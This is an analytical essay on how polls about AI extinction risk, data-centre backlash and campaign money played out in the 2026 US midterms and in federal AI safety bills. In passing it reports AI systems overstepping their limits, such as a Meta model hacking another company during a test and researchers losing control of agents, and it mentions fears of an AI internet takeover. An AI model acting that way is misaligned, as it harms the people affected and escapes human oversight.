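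Exit polls found that more than half of voters considered data centres a major factor in their vote, though not the most important one. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities opposed having one built in their community and that most of these opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans were also opposed, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

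The gap between "more than half" and the 3% in NBC's October poll also comes from how pollsters ask the question. A voter who voted based on her bills can truthfully call data centres a major factor if she blames them for the price of electricity. Reason describes electricity prices as voters' main concern about data centres. In Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), Democratic consultant Larry Huynh said that the election was about "costs and corruption", and that data centres combined the two because their builders got tax breaks while voters' bills rose.

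Other voter surveys also point to costs and Trump. CBS News (2026) found that people who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) describes a survey of about 80,000 voters. Most called the economy or the state of democracy the top issue, and about 4 in 10 said they wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump.

Data centres may still have helped Democrats in particular places. In Ohio's Senate race, voters who opposed a local data centre supported the Democratic winner, Sherrod Brown, according to CBS News. The Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had all campaigned against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also credits anger over data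 centres with helping Democrats. An exit poll by Hart Research gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, but Climate Power, which publicised the result, had an interest in it, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026).

These results can't show how many votes the issue changed, because people who dislike data centres may already have planned to vote Democratic. Democrats who ran advertisements about data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. *Reason* suggests that nearly all candidates had turned against data centres, so Democrats gained little by attacking them. Campaigns may instead have used these advertisements mainly in difficult races.

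Newsweek tried to measure the effect by scoring every member of Congress on AI policy. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published, 13 were "boosters" of AI. That count means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If 80% of all House Republicans were boosters, a random group of 15 would include 12 on average.

Jobs are another separate concern. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete rose from 20% to 27% in a year. Like a higher electricity bill, a lost job would affect the voter personally and perhaps soon. None of the reports on the exit polls mentions a question about extinction, so any votes changed by worry about extinction cannot be separated from those cast over prices, jobs and Trump.

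### What the campaign money shows

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI policy. Leading the Future wants light regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The rival network, Public First, is backed by Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. It is a different organization from the London pollster of the same name. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

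The race closest to a vote on AI safety was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June. Alex Bores, one of the candidates, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York AI law. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and the pro-safeguard network spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Voters who cared about the subject could reasonably have chosen either man, so Bores's defeat doesn't clearly show that voters rejected AI safety.

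The networks mostly stayed out of close races in the autumn. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found shortly before the election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told him that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. But backing safe candidates can also be a cheap way to win goodwill with people who are certain to be in Congress, so the pattern doesn't prove that the networks feared voters.

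In Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive general-election race, groups linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". However, most Republicans backed by either network lost, according to Stan. If voters had been punishing opposition to AI safeguards, Republicans backed by the pro-safeguard side should have done better. Their losses fit better with a general swing against Republicans.

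White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the following morning. AI groups contributed only about a third of the $250 million, so the result is at least as much evidence about cryptocurrency as about AI.

Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, according to Newsweek, more than the AI super PACs spent in total. They evidently expected electricity bills and local construction to influence voters. None of the accounts of the campaign describes comparable spending on advertising about extinction.

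### Are the answers cheap talk?

This gives some support to the view that survey answers about extinction don't reflect serious worry. A person can tell a pollster that AI might destroy humanity without changing anything about her life or her vote. If people who say this meant it, they should rank AI higher as an issue than others do, and in The Argument's poll they hardly did.

The long time scale can explain only part of this. Suppose a voter puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 60% and spreads it evenly over the years. The chance during a two-year term of Congress is then about 1.6%, dozens of times her chance of dying in a road accident in that time. If she took that number literally, she would have good reason to put AI near the top of her list of priorities. Many people who call extinction "likely" therefore probably don't believe it in the way they believe that prices are rising.

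But people can also sincerely fear something that they don't think their vote affects. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing his job. He also brought up the *Terminator* films, and said of AI's future, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", as Fortune reports. The same article describes an AP-NORC poll in which few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. Newsweek's scorecard partly supports that view. On average, Republicans and Democrats in Congress had similar positions on AI safety and were far apart only on data centres, so voters who fear AI would struggle to choose between the parties on that basis.

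The view that this worry is empty talk is correct that it doesn't drive votes, but the claim that people are insincere is unproven. The 63% in Public First's poll should not be read as a bloc of voters waiting for a candidate who promises to prevent extinction.

### The comparison with abortion

The Argument's analysts think this could change quickly. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, compared AI with abortion. He said that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that had protected abortion rights nationally, was already unpopular, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 midterms until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling that June. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make voters care about AI in the same way.

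Jain and Yank-Jacobs are right that an issue with a low ranking can still become important. Data centres, a more recent example than abortion, were practically a non-issue in 2025, according to Reason, but helped to decide local ballots across the country a year later. In the magazine's own poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. That fits the idea that people react once a danger becomes real, though two industries are too few to establish it.

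The comparison with *Roe* is less convincing in other respects. The two parties had held opposite positions on abortion for decades, so voters knew whom to blame, and the ruling changed the law in many states almost at once. After an AI disaster, voters might blame a company, a foreign government or both parties. Voters also can't react to extinction after it happens, so they would have to take a smaller disaster as a sign of a much larger one, which is harder than opposing a ban already in force.

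The summer of 2026 tested the idea on a small scale. Fear of extinction probably rose after the break-ins and warnings, but the economy still dominated voters' concerns in October. The break-ins hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so they resemble the years of warnings before the ruling on *Roe* more than the ruling itself. Jain said that anyone who "knows" the political implications of AI is lying, and he didn't claim to know what a larger event would do.

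## Reactions in Washington

No politician or official appears to have publicly cited the Public First poll. Most comments from Washington that week responded to Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, and many came before Politico published the results on 16 September. Journalists linked the poll to politicians' remarks instead. Common Dreams put the 63% in a headline that day, next to a call from Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, to "pump the brakes until we have rules in place". Van Hollen wanted mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime, but nothing in the quotation suggests that he was responding to the poll. It is unclear whether he wanted a pause or only slower development.

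### Trump and the race with China

President Trump dismissed the warnings at least four times in two weeks, three of them before the poll came out. Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026), published on 11 September, reports that his priority was staying ahead of China. Two days later, at his golf resort in Ireland, he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising the subject and said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026)). He then called fears of imminent extinction a "hoax" and said the only guardrails needed were a smart president and the United States itself (Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026)). On 21 September he said that robots would not be attacking people any time soon (Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings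 and vows to hit the gas* (2026)).

His argument about China works only if the United States would lose its lead by slowing down and if the winner can control what it builds. The first condition is plausible if American companies slow down alone, which is why Amodei also proposed an understanding with authoritarian governments. The people warning about AI dispute the second, and if nobody can control a superintelligent system, Americans gain little by building it before China does.

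Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made a similar argument on CNN on 13 September. NPR reports that he opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us" and wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer. But Amodei had asked for a slower pace, not a moratorium.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending they needed permission. He also suspected a selfish motive, since a damaging cyberattack by their products would expose them to huge liability claims. Sacks was right that no law stopped either company from slowing down. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, which is the usual reason for wanting rules that bind everyone. And if the companies do fear liability for such an attack, they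 presumably think one could happen.

By December the administration was doing more about safety than Trump's words in September suggested. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force had given developers of the most advanced AI until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes the administration's approach as amounting to approval of advanced models before release.

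### Republicans who want safeguards

Some Republicans in Congress had been calling for rules long before the September poll. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri complained in 2025 that AI corporations "do whatever they want", according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). He and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers above a certain level of computing power would have to take part before releasing a system, or face steep daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

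In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Lieu's office. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, planned to introduce his own bill on 16 September requiring developers to include a way to shut down their systems.

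Ted Cruz's position is harder to classify. In 2025 the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove his provision blocking state AI rules. By September 2026 he was negotiating a federal safety bill with the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that a bipartisan Senate bill could appear the following week. A Senate draft, probably of the same bill, would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A Republican could therefore support federal safeguards partly to override stricter state ones.

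Others in both parties doubted that Congress would act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Rick Scott, a Republican senator from Florida, listed unfinished business such as the budget and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." In July, Warner had proposed mandatory government testing of the most advanced models (Curi, 2026, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan*). In the House, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

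### Sanders, Schiff and the campaign groups

After Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, said that companies were losing control of their technology and that development of more powerful AI had to stop. MeriTalk reports that his office also accused the companies of doing nothing meaningful to back up their promises to pause if AI became too dangerous. Sanders was due to host a briefing with AI researchers on the day Politico published the poll.

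Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, had published his own appeal on 13 September. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) cited expert warnings and researchers losing control of AI agents. Schiff wanted independent monitors inside AI companies, much as Amodei had proposed the day before, but required by law.

On 16 September, campaign groups wrote to the Senate's leaders to call for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and continued freedom for states to pass stricter laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026), whose signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They mentioned "rising public concern" without citing a poll, and relied mainly on the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts.

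Later, on 24 September, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies. On 7 October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms from AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

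### What the companies offered

The Express Tribune reported on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working to create an AI standards body. The plan predated the poll's publication, so it can't have been a response to it. A shared body could help with the problem that Sacks ignored, because no company would have to accept a restriction unless its rivals did too. But the companies could set weak standards, and any firm could refuse to join. On 16 September, the campaign groups argued that AI companies could not be trusted to set public safety rules. Most of the public would probably agree, given how little it trusts the companies' leaders.

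AI companies were also lobbying for regulation. On 9 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described the company's efforts to get Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements. Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's former chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had never known an industry to ask for regulation like this.

Companies can ask for regulation and still want a weak version of it. In October, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the main House bill and might even make it harder for the government to stop the release of a dangerous model. Such a bill fits poorly with the essay Amodei had published a month earlier.

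### Should Congress act on such polls?

A poll can't measure how dangerous AI is. The chance that AI will destroy humanity depends on how the systems work and what people do with them, and most respondents know little about either. The danger would be the same if 63% had seen no risk. Congress has access to classified briefings and expert testimony that the public never sees, and voters elect representatives partly to study such questions properly.

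The polls don't point to one policy. Support for a pause ranged from 21% to 68% depending on the alternatives offered, so a senator could cite a poll to support almost any position except having no rules. Public First interviewed people just after several days of alarming news, which may have affected their answers, whereas a law can last for decades. Voters also may not care enough to accept a policy's drawbacks. Gold reported that in the September poll for Alex Bores's organisation, AI came last on a list of 13 issues that voters cared about.

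Strict AI regulation could do serious harm. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that two of Hawley's bills would set American AI and the economy back. One of them would let people sue AI developers as they sue the makers of other faulty products. Companies objected to the audits and data-sharing requirements in an earlier House draft, which carried penalties of $1 million per violation (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Strict rules could also protect the largest companies from competitors that can't afford to comply. If Trump and Johnson are right about China, the United States could lose its lead in AI.

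The best argument for listening to the public is that experts can estimate a risk but have no special authority to decide whether it is worth taking. Everyone would bear the consequences if AI went badly wrong, so everyone should have a say in how much danger to accept for its benefits. Polls are an imperfect guide to what people would accept, but elections are a worse one because a vote for a candidate combines views on dozens of subjects.

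Some results also hold up when the question mentions a downside. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported safety standards even if they slow development. The low priority voters give AI doesn't weaken such results much. Few voters would rank aviation safety among their top issues, but most would be angry if Congress stopped regulating it. Waiting until AI becomes a top issue may mean waiting for the kind of crisis Warner described, and nobody could learn from a crisis that caused human extinction.

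The objections to treating the 63% as evidence of danger, or the 48% as a mandate for a pause, are strong. The objections to safety rules are much weaker, since large majorities in both parties support such rules, including in polls with quite different wording. Legislators would still need experts to decide what the rules should be.

### The bills in early December

None of the main federal proposals on advanced AI had become law by 4 December 2026. The table gives four of them.

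| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders (independent), Rep. Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Introduced in September |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Set up independent evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Revised bill proposed |
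| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Require approval before the release of an advanced model | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Put government evaluators inside companies, set binding standards and allow limits on the pace of development | Discussion draft |

The details of the superintelligence ban come from Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Of the four, the ban is closest to the pause that 48% chose in Public First's poll, and it resembles the bill that Data for Progress tested. However, far fewer people wanted to stop development when they could choose to slow it instead. Public First's pause statement described today's AI as "good enough", so many people who chose it presumably want to keep using it. If Reason is right that the bill would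 outlaw existing systems, it goes further than the pause they chose.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill from Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the bill's requirements, which increased with a developer's size. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly independent audit.

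The July text defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds (Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). So a legislator could support the bill without believing AI might cause extinction. The internet takeover that Amodei feared would far exceed this threshold.

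The original FRONTIER Act would have overridden some state laws. One supporter, the California Democrat Scott Peters, praised its uniform standards in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Obernolte's office. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte is no longer a formal sponsor, though the two are still talking. The revised bill only partly matches what the public told Quinnipiac, since it provides for independent checks but sets no binding federal standards for companies.

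Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service reported on 3 December, does more to satisfy that demand. It would require approval before release, much as the government does for new drugs. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, majorities of both parties preferred that approach to companies' own tests.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the combination of slower development and strict standards that most Americans seem to want. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and the draft text around the start of December. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could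 limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight. In Hashim and colleagues' reading, it could effectively ban fully automated AI research. That fits the high priority Americans gave human control of AI in AP-NORC's poll.

The bill's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in mid-2028, well after the 6 to 12 months that Amodei's warning covered.

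All four proposals will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.

### Did the poll influence any of this?

The poll was published too late to have had much influence on these bills, negotiations and events. Warner's testing bill, the original FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act date from July. Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating by 10 September, and Sanders and Kennedy had already planned their 16 September events when Politico published the results.

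The sponsors cited reasons other than the poll for their bills. Lieu cited the Hugging Face break-in. Rep. Whitesides's office presented another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as a direct response to the July petition from more than 1,300 AI company employees. Schiff cited experts and incidents in September. The MONITOR and SAFE AI bills came later, so the poll could have influenced them, but by then their sponsors had also seen an election, further polls and more disclosures from AI companies.

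In December, Moran argued that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries about AI, and Trahan argued that Democrats shouldn't wait until then to deliver the safeguards voters want. The many polls of 2026, together with the midterm elections, may well have influenced them both. There is no evidence that this poll had a separate effect, but politicians don't always reveal what persuades them. They also commission private polls, and a published poll can reassure a nervous legislator who never mentions it in a speech.

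### How often does policy follow opinion?

*Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) compared 357 significant changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 with changes in policy. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and more often when the opinion change was large or the issue was prominent. Fear of extinction from AI has probably risen only modestly since April 2026, and few voters make AI a priority, so AI doesn't strongly meet either condition.

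Gilens and Page (2014) were more pessimistic in *Testing Theories of American Politics*. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policies from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each policy within four years. Once they accounted for the views of affluent Americans and interest groups, the views of average citizens had almost no separate effect. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

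*When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) disputes their conclusion, pointing out that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the same proposals, which makes it hard to tell whose views mattered. The 43% figure doesn't depend on who is right. If AI were a typical issue, safety standards with 86% support would have a slightly less than even chance of becoming law within four years.

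AI may not be typical, because its industry is divided. OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory rules, while its president helps to fund a political network that wants light regulation. A united industry could probably block most bills, so this division gives legislators more freedom. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, so anything that passes before 2029 will probably need his consent or substantial Republican support. Rules on audits, incident reports and testing have a realistic chance of passing on those terms, especially since the White House already wants outside auditors. A pause or a ban on superintelligence is much less likely to pass, unless a serious disaster changes Republicans' minds.
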